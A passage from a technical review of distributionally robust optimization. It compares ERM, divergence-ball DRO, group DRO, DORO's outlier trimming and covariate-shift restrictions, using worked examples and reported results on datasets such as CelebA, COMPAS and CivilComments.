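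An adversary that reweights single points can raise the weight of B's mistakes just as it can raise A's, so A keeps its lead. An adversary that reweights groups cannot raise B's error, which is the same in both groups, but it can raise A's by increasing the small group's share from 10 to 25 per cent. For moderate radii, the worst-case error over groups is the ordinary error plus $\sqrt{2r}$ times the standard deviation of the group error rates, which is 15 percentage points for A and zero for B. Two models with the same ordinary error can thus have different worst-case errors over groups.

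Computing the group weights adds almost no computation to training, because they depend only on each group's average loss. For linear models, Hu and colleagues prove only that the parameters converge at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$. At that rate, halving the estimation error could take 16 times as much data, although they expect that a proof for a specific divergence could give a faster rate.

### The test on eight datasets

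Hu and colleagues compared ERM, DRO over a divergence ball and DRO over their structured set on eight classification datasets. They used linear models with cross-entropy, chose the regularization strength by cross-validation, and repeated each test on 50 random splits. In the results below, the groups are the classes and both uncertainty sets have a KL radius of 0.5, which lets an adversary raise a class's share of the data from 25 to about 73 per cent. The worst case is the highest test error that a change in class shares within that radius can produce. All figures are percentages.

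| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM | Ball | Structured | Worst-case error: ERM | Ball | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

On the Adult dataset of census records, the divergence ball changed almost nothing. The structured set cut the worst-case error by 11.3 percentage points but raised ordinary error by 3.4 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the class shares are to change.

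The researchers also ran four tests in which they merged several classes into one and used the original classes as groups. Across all twelve comparisons, the structured set gave a lower worst-case error than ERM in eleven and tied on Satimage, where it still raised the ordinary error by 7 points. The divergence ball gave a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve, though only slightly on Adult. By the monotonicity theorem, a higher ordinary error also means a higher worst-case error over the ball, at least while the worst-case error is below 100 per cent. So divergence DRO tended to do worse than ERM on its own criterion when that criterion was measured in classification error. With cross-entropy as the loss, each method did best on the objective it had minimized, so the optimization had worked. Hu and colleagues suspect that sensitivity to outliers caused the extra mistakes.

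The test favours the structured set because it measures the worst case over the same groups and radius used in training. It shows that a developer who correctly predicts the kind of shift can protect against it, but it gives little evidence about real shifts that nobody predicted. The ball also did better than ERM under class shifts on Blood and Letter, though its results on Blood varied widely between splits.

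### Networks that fit every training point

Structure in the uncertainty set doesn't help if the model reaches zero loss on all the training data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study every method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, whether the weights are fixed or change at each step. These methods include CVaR, DRO over a chi-square ball, and group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group on a given list.

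Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with the squared loss and more parameters than data points. A step of gradient descent with step size $\kappa$ is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\kappa\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

The weights affect how much of each input a step adds, but the parameters always equal the starting point plus some combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. For example, let $x_1=(1,0,1)$ have the label 3 and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ the label 0, and start from zero. Infinitely many parameter vectors fit both labels, including $(3,0,0)$. But training can only reach vectors of the form $ax_1+bx_2$, and fitting both labels requires $2a+b=3$ and $a+2b=0$, so it must end at $(2,-1,1)$. Giving the second point a hundred times more weight changes the path and speed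 of training, but it still ends at the same vector.

Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model of 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved that, for fully connected networks, the reweighted model's prediction on any new input approaches the ERM model's as the width grows. That proof assumes a small learning rate and weights that converge to positive values. CVaR's weights may not do so, because it gives easy points no weight. The linear result only requires the training error to go to zero.

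With the logistic loss, the parameters never settle, because once every point is on the correct side, larger parameters always lower the loss. Their direction does settle, on the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. At large margins the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and

$$10\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-2.3)}$$

so giving a point ten times the weight is like reducing its margin by 2.3. That matters while margins are around 5, but hardly at all once training has pushed them to 500.

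*On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) connects these results to DRO by showing that, when the set contains $K$ distributions, a DRO solution is also a stationary point of ordinary training on some mixture of them. At a local minimum of the worst expected loss, some weighted average of the $K$ gradients must be zero, because otherwise a small step in some direction would lower all $K$ losses and therefore their maximum. The weights in that average define the mixture. If the losses are convex, the stationary point is a minimum, and a developer who knew the right mixture could use ERM.

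Without convexity, the equivalence can fail. Słowik and Bottou give the example of the losses $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, each with a tiny quadratic term added. The larger of the two is lowest at $w=0$, where both are 0.76. Their average has a local maximum there, so ordinary training on an equal mixture moves away from the robust solution. They suspect that large networks rarely have this problem, but say this needs more evidence. Large networks have a different problem. If the loss is near zero on every training point, it is near zero for every mixture, so neither DRO nor rebalancing has anything left to change.

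### When the weights still matter

The theorems don't apply in several cases, most obviously when the model can't fit all the data. In an illustration by Słowik and Bottou, a linear classifier trained with ERM is right on 97 per cent of a majority group and 58 per cent of a minority group, while DRO over the two groups gives 83 and 82 per cent. No single straight boundary is best for both groups, so the result depends on the weight each group gets.

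The rare-class gains that Duchi and Namkoong reported on the HIV-1 and Reuters data also came from linear models. But the HIV-1 problem has nearly nine features for every training example, so a shortage of parameters can't explain them. The fixed limit on parameter size seems a better explanation, which would make the gains evidence for strong regularization. The gains don't contradict the monotonicity theorem either. On the HIV-1 data, the overall error also fell, so the worst-case error over any chi-square ball either fell too or was already 100 per cent.

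Zhai and colleagues show how strong the regularization has to be. If a wide network with a penalty on its distance from the starting parameters still gets its squared training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. On the six images of digits, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. Only a penalty of 10 separated them, and it kept the training loss well above zero. This fits earlier experiments in which group DRO kept a high worst-group accuracy only with regularization strong enough to reduce training accuracy. Słowik and Bottou also cite a finding that simple rebalancing can help the worst group as much as regularized group DRO. So if the groups are known, the adversary may be unnecessary even when the weights affect the trained model.

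Early stopping helps for a different reason. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four digit classes, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network separated the two large classes by step 40 but the two small ones only at step 183. With class weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model of a network, small classes take about $\sqrt R$ times as long to tell apart as large ones, where $R$ is the ratio of the class sizes. Suitable weights make these times equal but don't change the end state, so a developer can keep the benefit by stopping after the weighted network has learned all the classes and before it reaches that state.

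These weights were fixed and the dataset was tiny, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the gain. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a project report, found the same fading effect on CIFAR-10 photographs but describes the early improvement as too small for firm conclusions. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but cite two broad comparisons on more realistic data in which reweighting methods still didn't significantly improve on ERM.

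Another option is to retrain only the last layer of a network on held-out data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting in this setting, where the number of trainable parameters is of the same order as the number of data points. A last layer with fewer parameters than data points usually can't fit them all, so weights can affect the final model. Duchi and Namkoong trained only a last layer in their experiment on typed digits, and the gains they found are consistent with this.

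Finally, changing the loss can keep the effect of the weights from fading. Zhai and colleagues describe a loss whose tail falls with the margin $m$ like $1/m^{a}$ instead of $e^{-m}$. With $a=1$, a tenfold weight has the same effect as dividing the margin by ten, however large the margin is, so the final direction of a linear classifier depends on the weights. Other losses directly require a larger margin for rare classes. Dividing a class's outputs by a constant changes the final classifier, whereas adding a constant to them affects only the path training takes to reach it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis report that reweighting can improve results further when combined with such losses, again through its effect early in training.

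## Outliers and wrong labels

A training point with a wrong label usually has a high loss, because a model that has learned the right pattern predicts a different label for it. A DRO adversary puts weight on high losses whatever their cause. Suppose that the 5 in the losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 comes from a wrong label. With $\alpha=1/2$, the CVaR is again 3.5, and the mislabelled point carries half of the weight. Without it, three points remain, and the worst half of them consists of the 2 and half of the 1:

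$$\frac{2+\tfrac12\cdot 1}{1.5}=\frac53\approx1.67$$

The wrong label therefore adds 1.83 to the CVaR, compared with 1 to the ordinary average. In general, if a fraction $\epsilon$ of the points have wrong labels and the highest losses, CVaR gives them a share $\epsilon/\alpha$ of the weight. When $\epsilon$ is 1 per cent, these points get 1 per cent of the weight in ERM, 10 per cent in CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$, and all of it at $\alpha=0.01$. Wrong labels matter more when a developer chooses a smaller $\alpha$ to protect smaller groups.

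In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) blamed such points for DRO's poor results on real data. They trained models on COMPAS, using 5,049 examples, to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their test accuracy fluctuated during training even though their losses fell steadily. The researchers then trained an ERM model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining examples, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20 per cent of the remaining labels made both DRO methods less accurate and unstable again but barely affected ERM.

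The flipped labels are better evidence because the cause is known there. ERM is wrong on about 31 per cent of COMPAS test cases, so many of the 1,000 removed examples may have been correct records of people whose behaviour the data can't predict. The adversary puts weight on such cases just as it does on wrong labels.

### Discarding the highest losses first

The standard model of such errors is Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. The training data come from a mixture

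$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon\tilde P$$

where $P$ is the clean distribution and $\tilde P$ can be anything. DORO, which stands for distributional and outlier robust optimization, considers every distribution $P'$ that could be the clean part of this mixture and uses the one with the lowest worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{P'}\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P')\le r}\;\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]\quad\text{with}\quad P_{\text{train}}=(1-\epsilon)P'+\epsilon\tilde P'\ \text{for some }\tilde P'$$

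For a given model, the best $P'$ leaves out the fraction $\epsilon$ of the data with the highest losses. With $\epsilon=1/4$, it drops the 5 from the four losses, and the CVaR of the other three is 1.67. In training, the algorithm sorts the losses in each minibatch, drops the largest, and takes a gradient step on the robust loss of the rest. With a batch of 400, $\epsilon=0.005$ and $\alpha=0.2$, it drops the two examples with the highest losses and trains on the next 80. It can use a dropped example again later if that example's loss falls relative to the others.

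Hashimoto and colleagues had left open whether a method could protect unknown groups and also resist outliers. Zhai and colleagues present DORO as a positive answer. Suppose that the root mean square of the loss on clean data is at most $\sigma$, and that $\epsilon$ is at least the true share of outliers, so that the true $P$ is among the candidates. Then the CVaR of the DORO solution on the clean distribution exceeds the lowest achievable CVaR by at most

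$$\frac{2\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}$$

With $\alpha=0.2$ and 1 per cent contamination, this is about $\sigma$, as large as the typical loss. If the fourth moment of the loss is bounded, the rate improves from $\epsilon^{1/2}$ to $\epsilon^{3/4}$. For a chi-square ball, whose dual squares the losses above its threshold, the same assumption gives only $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so halving the error bound requires reducing contamination sixteenfold. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these exponents under the same assumptions.

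The DORO paper also bounds the loss of the worst group with a share of at least $\alpha$. This loss is at most the larger of three times the CVaR version of the DORO objective on the contaminated data and $(3\sigma/\alpha)\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}$. On clean data, it is at most the ordinary CVaR.

The first guarantee assumes unlimited data and an exact minimizer, which the algorithm may not find. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* objects that the algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean. For example, suppose that 60 per cent of the data are at 0, 40 per cent are outliers at 1, and the loss is $(\theta-z)^2$. At $\theta=2/3$ the clean points are farther from $\theta$ than the outliers are, so trimming 40 per cent of the data removes only clean points. One third of the remaining data are at 0 and two thirds are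 at 1, so their mean is again $2/3$ and the algorithm stays there. The 2025 paper also finds the rates weak for familiar problems. With a quadratic loss, a bound of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ on the excess loss allows a parameter error of order $\epsilon^{1/4}$, where robust statistics can achieve $\epsilon^{3/4}$. The two results are compatible because Zhai and colleagues' lower bound allows for less convenient loss functions.

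### Results with and without group labels

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS with a small neural network, and on two larger datasets, CelebA and CivilComments. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task is to recognize blond hair. For CivilComments, they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize toxic comments, using 269,038 for training. They measured the worst accuracy over four overlapping groups on COMPAS and 16 on each of the other datasets. All results are percentages.

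| Method | COMPAS: average | Worst group | CelebA: average | Worst group | CivilComments: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 | 68.8 | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 67.9 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.6 | 69.2 | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

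The clearest gain is for CVaR on CelebA, where trimming recovers ten points of average accuracy and adds almost six points of worst-group accuracy. On COMPAS, DORO beats ERM by less than half a point. On CivilComments, the 95 per cent intervals for worst-group accuracy overlap, and on CelebA, DORO lowers the average accuracy of the chi-square version. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as consistent.

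The choice of model can matter much more than any of these objectives. ERM with BERT classified 65 per cent of the worst CivilComments group correctly, compared with about 2 per cent for the linear classifier in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*.

DORO also makes training steadier, but not steady. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy from one epoch to the next was 21 percentage points for CVaR and 17 with DORO, compared with 9 for ERM. The result therefore depends heavily on which epoch's model one keeps. Zhai and colleagues kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set *with group labels*, and they tuned $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ for worst-group accuracy as well. They then tried choosing the CelebA model without group labels, by its average validation accuracy. In this comparison $\alpha$ is 0.2 for all the robust methods:

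| Method | Worst-group accuracy, chosen with group labels (%) | Chosen by average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 |
| Chi-square | 63.4 | 20.7 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 |

When models are selected without group labels, DORO's entire advantage over ERM disappears. Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR or the lowest DORO loss didn't help, and ERM still had the best worst-group accuracy. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the field needs better selection methods, not that ERM is the better way to train. But these results give a developer who can't identify the groups no reason to prefer DORO.

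### The most and least favourable distributions

Trimming and upweighting pull in opposite directions because they answer different problems. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain the difference by the order of events. In DRO, the developer trains on clean data and nature changes the distribution afterwards, so the developer prepares for the worst distribution near the data. In robust statistics, nature has already corrupted the data and can do no more harm. The statistician can look for a nearby distribution that the data might have had before the corruption, and Blanchet and colleagues describe this as choosing the most favourable one:

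$$\min_\theta\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]\qquad\text{versus}\qquad\min_\theta\min_{Q\in\mathcal R}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]$$

Suppose both use the same set, in which no point may have more than half the weight. For the losses 0, 1, 2 and 5, the average loss is 3.5 under the least favourable distribution and 0.5 under the most favourable one.

The favourable choice can reproduce a classical robust estimator. Take the squared distance $(\theta-z_i)^2$ as the loss, and let the statistician choose any positive weights $w_i$ with $\sum_i 1/w_i=n^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

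$$\sum_i w_i(\theta-z_i)^2\;\ge\;\left(\frac1n\sum_i|\theta-z_i|\right)^2$$

and weights proportional to $1/|\theta-z_i|$ attain the bound. Minimizing over $\theta$ then gives the median. For the data 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, the mean is 21.2 and the median is 2. The price is convexity, which a minimum of convex functions usually lacks, and this is why trimming can get stuck.

DORO first assumes the best about which data are clean, then the worst about how the clean distribution might change. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same optimistic assumption to a smoother criterion that penalizes uncertainty without optimizing only for the worst case.

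### Combining trimming with distance

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, consider data with two faults at once. Every point may have moved a little, and a fraction $\epsilon$ may be arbitrary. An ordinary Wasserstein ball copes badly with the second fault. If 1 per cent of the data lies 1,000 units from where it should, the Wasserstein distance to the clean distribution is 10 even when all the other points are exact, and a ball of radius 10 lets the adversary move every point by 10 units. Their distance ignores the fraction of mass that is most expensive to move:

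$$W^\epsilon(\hat P,Q)=\min_{P':\,\mathrm{TV}(P',\hat P)\le\epsilon}W(P',Q)$$

where TV is the total variation distance. In the example it is zero.

The uncertainty set contains every $Q$ with $W^\epsilon(\hat P,Q)\le\rho$ that also satisfies an assumption about clean data, such as a limit on its variance in every direction. Without this assumption, the adversary could put the fraction $\epsilon$ of mass that the distance ignores arbitrarily far away. The method trains for the worst clean distribution that could have produced the data, whereas DORO picks the most favourable explanation. A min-max problem can therefore also handle data that are already contaminated.

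If the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction and the best model's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the guarantee bounds the excess loss on the clean distribution by a quantity of order $L(\rho+\sqrt{d\epsilon})$ in $d$ dimensions. If the clean data also have thin, Gaussian-like tails, the second term in the parentheses falls to about $\epsilon\sqrt{d+\log(1/\epsilon)}$. With 100 dimensions and 1 per cent contamination, that term falls from 1 to about 0.1. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO has no such bound, because a few outliers can make its excess loss arbitrarily large in simple regression problems. Nietert and colleagues also point out that DORO's theory needs a condition on the loss of every model, while theirs needs one only for the best model, and that DORO doesn't protect against small movements of the data points.

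*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* applies Huber's mixture to the future. A credal set is a convex set of plausible distributions in the theory of imprecise probability. The paper assumes that the training data are clean and that a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases in use may be anything. The worst-case loss is then

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb E_{P_c}[\ell]+\epsilon\,\max_{z\in B}\ell(z)$$

where $P_c$ is a distribution fitted to the data and restricted to $B$, a region that contains most of the data. Without $B$, the maximum would often be infinite. CVaR also fits this picture, but with the mixture reversed. It lets the adversary delete the easiest cases, while the credal set lets it add hard ones, and a total variation ball allows both.

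To find $B$, the method sets aside some of the data, scores each point by its distance from the centre, and chooses a cutoff. With 1,000 points set aside, the paper's rule of thumb leaves about 10 outside $B$. With 95 per cent confidence, $B$ then contains at least 94.7 per cent of the training distribution, and a separate term in the guarantee covers the rest. Like DORO, the method excludes extreme points before it takes a worst case, but it selects them by distance from the centre rather than by loss. It therefore keeps hard examples that lie near the centre, including ordinary-looking comments with the wrong label.

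On CivilComments, the exclusion alone barely changed group DRO's worst-group accuracy, which was 45.6 per cent on the full data and 45.3 per cent after the filter. Adding the maximum over $B$ raised it to 51.6 per cent. In a test on house prices, models trained in eastern California and used in the west had a mean error of about 107,000 dollars with the credal set, compared with 123,000 for a Wasserstein ball, 127,000 for ERM and 130,000 for CVaR. The paper also reports better results than outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO on a simulated stock-ordering problem with sudden surges in demand. The training data for that problem were clean and the surges came only in the test, so the comparison is little evidence of how the methods handle the contamination that Nietert and colleagues had in mind.

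### A rare group or a batch of errors

All these methods need a value for $\epsilon$, and the training data can't supply it. Zhai and colleagues' lower bound rests on an example that shows why. Model A has a loss of 0 on 99 per cent of the data and 10 on the remaining 1 per cent. Model B has a loss of 0.5 everywhere. With $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR on the clean distribution depends on what the 1 per cent is:

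| The 1 per cent with high loss | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| A real group | 1 | 0.5 |
| Errors in the data | 0 | 0.5 |

The training data are identical in both rows, so collecting more doesn't help. Ordinary CVaR chooses B and DORO with $\epsilon=0.01$ chooses A, and each is wrong in one row.

A developer who knows the group sizes can limit how much of each group trimming removes. Trimming a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data removes at most $\epsilon/\beta$ of a group with share $\beta$, so at $\epsilon=0.005$ a 5 per cent group loses at most a tenth of its examples. The smallest CelebA group, blond men, has 1,387 photographs, or 0.85 per cent of the data. At the same $\epsilon$, trimming removes about 814 photographs, which could include more than half of this group. Worst-group accuracy rose anyway, which suggests that DORO mostly discarded other images.

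Otherwise the developer needs information beyond the losses. Group labels on a few hundred examples would show whether the discarded points come mainly from one group. Assumptions about clean data, such as the variance limit of Nietert and colleagues, can rule out points that are very far away, but they also rule out any real group that far away. The most direct check is to have people relabel a random sample of the points with the highest losses. If they confirm the original labels, trimming those points discards valid data.

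The inputs can also help distinguish a real group from wrong labels. Labels in a real group usually follow some pattern, so a model trained on half of the suspicious points should predict the other half well, which it couldn't do if the labels were random mistakes. But systematic mistakes would pass this test too. If annotators marked harmless comments in one dialect as toxic, the wrong labels would be as predictable as right ones, and only someone who knows the dialect could tell the difference.

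## Sets limited to changes in inputs or in group proportions

An adversary can concentrate on wrong labels only if it may weight each combination of input and label separately. A distribution over inputs $x$ and labels $y$ has two factors,

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

and an ordinary divergence ball or tail loss lets the adversary change both. If it may change only $p(x)$, the set contains only covariate shifts. The adversary can still make an input more common, but all the labels that occur with that input, right or wrong, become more common in the same proportion.

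Suppose that half the data have input A and half have input B. On A, the label is 0 in 80 per cent of cases and 10 in the rest, and the input doesn't show which. A model that predicts 0 on A has an average absolute loss of 2 there. On B it is always off by 3. With $\alpha=0.1$, an adversary that selects cases can take the tenth of the data with input A and label 10, so the worst average loss is 10. This selection raises the probability of a 10 on A from 20 to 100 per cent, which no change in the mix of inputs could do. If the adversary can select only by input, its most damaging choice is B, where the average loss is 3.

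The choice of set also affects which model DRO prefers. A second model predicts 5 on A and is again off by 3 on B:

| Prediction on A | Average loss on A | Loss on B | Worst tenth of cases | Worst tenth of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

DRO over cases picks the second model, which more than doubles the average loss on A to hedge against noise.

### The worst subpopulation of inputs

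Write $r_\theta(x)=\mathbb E[\ell(\theta;(x,Y))\mid X=x]$ for the conditional risk, the average loss over the labels that an input can have. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, minimize the CVaR of the conditional risk instead of the CVaR of the loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(r_\theta(X)-\eta,0)\big]\right\}$$

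For a given model, the minimum over $\eta$ is the highest average loss over all subpopulations of inputs that make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, assuming the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same. It never exceeds the CVaR of the loss, and the two are equal if the input determines the label. So if each image in a dataset has one correct label, restricting the adversary to changes in inputs does not by itself rule out any subpopulation.

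In one of their examples, 15 per cent of the points lie to the left of zero and have no noise, while the rest lie to the right and are very noisy. The model is a line through the origin. ERM fits the right side and has an average loss of 1 on the left. Under this fit, the worst 15 per cent of cases have an average loss of about 1.9, and three quarters of them are noisy points from the majority. The worst 15 per cent of inputs have an average loss of about 1.2, which is much closer to the minority's loss.

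However, most datasets have only one label per input, so the only direct estimate of $r_\theta(x)$ is the observed loss, and using it gives the CVaR of the loss again. Repeated labels solve this problem because the loss can be averaged over them. On input A, averaging over a hundred labels would estimate the average loss of 2 with a standard error of 0.4. With $m$ labels for each of $n$ inputs, the error in the worst-case estimate is of order $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt n$ for a fixed $\alpha$. Repeated labels can be collected when several annotators can label the same sentence, but not when the label is a patient's outcome, which occurs only once.

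Without repeated labels, Duchi and colleagues start from the identity

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(r_\theta(X)-\eta,0)\big]=\max_{0\le h(x)\le1}\;\mathbb E\big[h(X)(\ell-\eta)\big]$$

Here $h$ determines how much of each input the adversary includes. The right-hand side contains the observed loss instead of the conditional risk, but label noise averages out over the population because $h$ can't depend on the label. In a sample where no input occurs twice, however, $h$ can still pick out single cases. The remedy is to assume that the conditional risk changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, and to make the adversary's weights change gradually too. The adversary then can't include a mislabelled case without including its neighbours.

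They tried three ways of imposing smoothness in simulations and kept the one that performed best. In its main version, it replaces the average of $\max(r_\theta-\eta,0)$ with the root mean square, which is never smaller. The dual form is

$$\min_{B\ge0}\left\{\left(\frac1n\sum_i\max\Big(\ell_i-\frac1n\sum_j(B_{ij}-B_{ji})-\eta,\,0\Big)^2\right)^{1/2}+\frac{L}{\epsilon n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|\,B_{ij}\right\}$$

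The number $B_{ij}$ is the amount of loss moved from case $i$ to case $j$, with a penalty proportional to the distance between them, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. If five neighbouring cases have losses of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, spreading the loss evenly gives each a 2, so the group ranks below a cluster in which every loss is 3. In practice the developer tunes the ratio $L/\epsilon$. When the ratio is zero, moving loss carries no penalty and the method becomes ERM. When it is very large, no loss moves and the adversary selects single cases again. The method needs a lot of computation because $B$ has $n^2$ entries, or four million for 2,000 cases.

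In theory, the method converges slowly. With $d$ input dimensions, the error relative to the best value of this upper bound shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, so halving it takes 2,048 times as much data when $d=10$. A faster guarantee, of order $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension, limits how far the objective can underestimate the worst case. If the assumed $L$ is large enough, a developer can therefore use the objective as a conservative bound well before the model is provably near the best one. In a simulation with 50 dimensions, the method beat both ERM and DRO over cases on the worst 5 per cent of inputs once it had more than 1,000 points, far sooner than the slower rate would suggest.

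The best test on real data uses word pairs that 13 people rated for similarity, because the repeated ratings let researchers measure the conditional risk. The researchers trained the models on 1,989 single ratings. ERM's predictions were close to random on the hardest 5 per cent of pairs. DRO over cases cut the error on those pairs by nearly half, and DRO over inputs cut it further. However, the researchers used repeated ratings to tune the smoothness constant, which most developers couldn't do.

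On the COMPAS data on reoffending, they measured the error of the worse-served group for each of seven yes-or-no attributes. ERM's error was between 37.5 and 44.6 per cent. Their method, DRO over inputs, lowered the error by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points on six attributes when run with the better of two smoothness constants, and raised it by 0.4 points on the seventh, whether the person was young. The paper's text reports the largest improvement between young and old, but its table doesn't show this. The closest equivalent method that selects cases raised the error on every attribute, by 4 to 11 points. DORO handled the same noisy records by discarding the highest losses, whereas DRO over inputs keeps every record and averages each loss with those of similar people.

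### Topics and known groups

A coarser restriction sorts the data into categories and lets the adversary change only their shares. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, used topics as the categories. Their method, topic CVaR, lets the adversary make any topic up to $1/\alpha$ times as common but keeps the distribution of sentences within each topic fixed. An algorithm first sorts the training sentences into ten topics. During training, the method keeps a running average of each topic's loss and gives each topic its maximum weight, starting with the highest loss, until the weights sum to 1. If three topics have losses of 60, 40 and 30 and shares of 10, 20 and 70 per cent, then at $\alpha=0.2$ the first gets its maximum weight of 0.5, the second gets the remaining 0.5, and the third gets none.

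If this adversary used raw losses, it would favor topics that are inherently harder to predict. Suppose the best possible loss is 5.0 on news and 3.0 on reviews, and the model's losses are 5.1 and 3.8. The adversary would choose news, where the model can reduce its loss by only 0.1. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the best possible loss, obtained from a simple word-pair model for each topic. The differences, called excess losses, are 0.1 for news and 0.8 for reviews, so the adversary chooses reviews.

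Topic CVaR was tested on restaurant reviews from Yelp and measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word (lower is better). A model trained on reviews alone had a perplexity of 32. When news made up 90 per cent of the training text, perplexity on reviews rose to 43, even though the number of review sentences stayed at 500,000. Topic CVaR reduced it by 5.5 points, half of the increase. Without topics, the adversary concentrated on garbled sentences and perplexity exceeded 80. A wrong choice of $\alpha$ raised perplexity by two to three points.

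This result is mainly of historical interest. The 2019 models trained on at most a few million sentences, and much larger models may have enough capacity to learn reviews and news equally well. Later methods still measure loss against a baseline, and use it to choose how much of each domain goes into pretraining data.

If the groups are known and their shares may change without limit, the worst mixture is a single group, and DRO over Hu and colleagues' structured set is then group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines each group by a label and a misleading attribute, such as water birds photographed on land. Changing the shares of these groups changes how well the background predicts the bird, but the image still shows which bird it is. On CelebA, networks trained until they fit every training photograph had a worst-group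 accuracy of 41.1 per cent with both ERM and group DRO. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 25.0 per cent for ERM and 88.3 per cent for group DRO, although group DRO's average accuracy was about three points lower than ERM's.

### Changing one mechanism at a time

A developer may expect a more specific change than a new mix of inputs. Hospitals, for example, differ in how often doctors order a test, even if their patients are alike. A diagnostic model may rely on the fact that someone ordered the test, since doctors order it mostly for patients they suspect are ill. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, divide the variables into three sets:

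$$p(z)\,p(w\mid z)\,p(v\mid w,z)$$

The adversary may change only the distribution of $w$ given $z$. In one example, $w$ records whether a doctor ordered a test, and $z$ contains the patient's demographics and disease status. The adversary selects the worst share $\alpha$ of cases separately within each value of $z$, so the patient population stays the same. In the dual form, the threshold $\eta$ becomes a function of $z$. With an ordinary covariate-shift set, the worst case for the model had a very different age distribution, so the evaluation would have tested a change in patients instead of a change in test ordering.

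The method evaluates a model that has already been trained. It estimates the conditional loss and the threshold with machine learning, then corrects for errors in both, so the worst-case estimate converges at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

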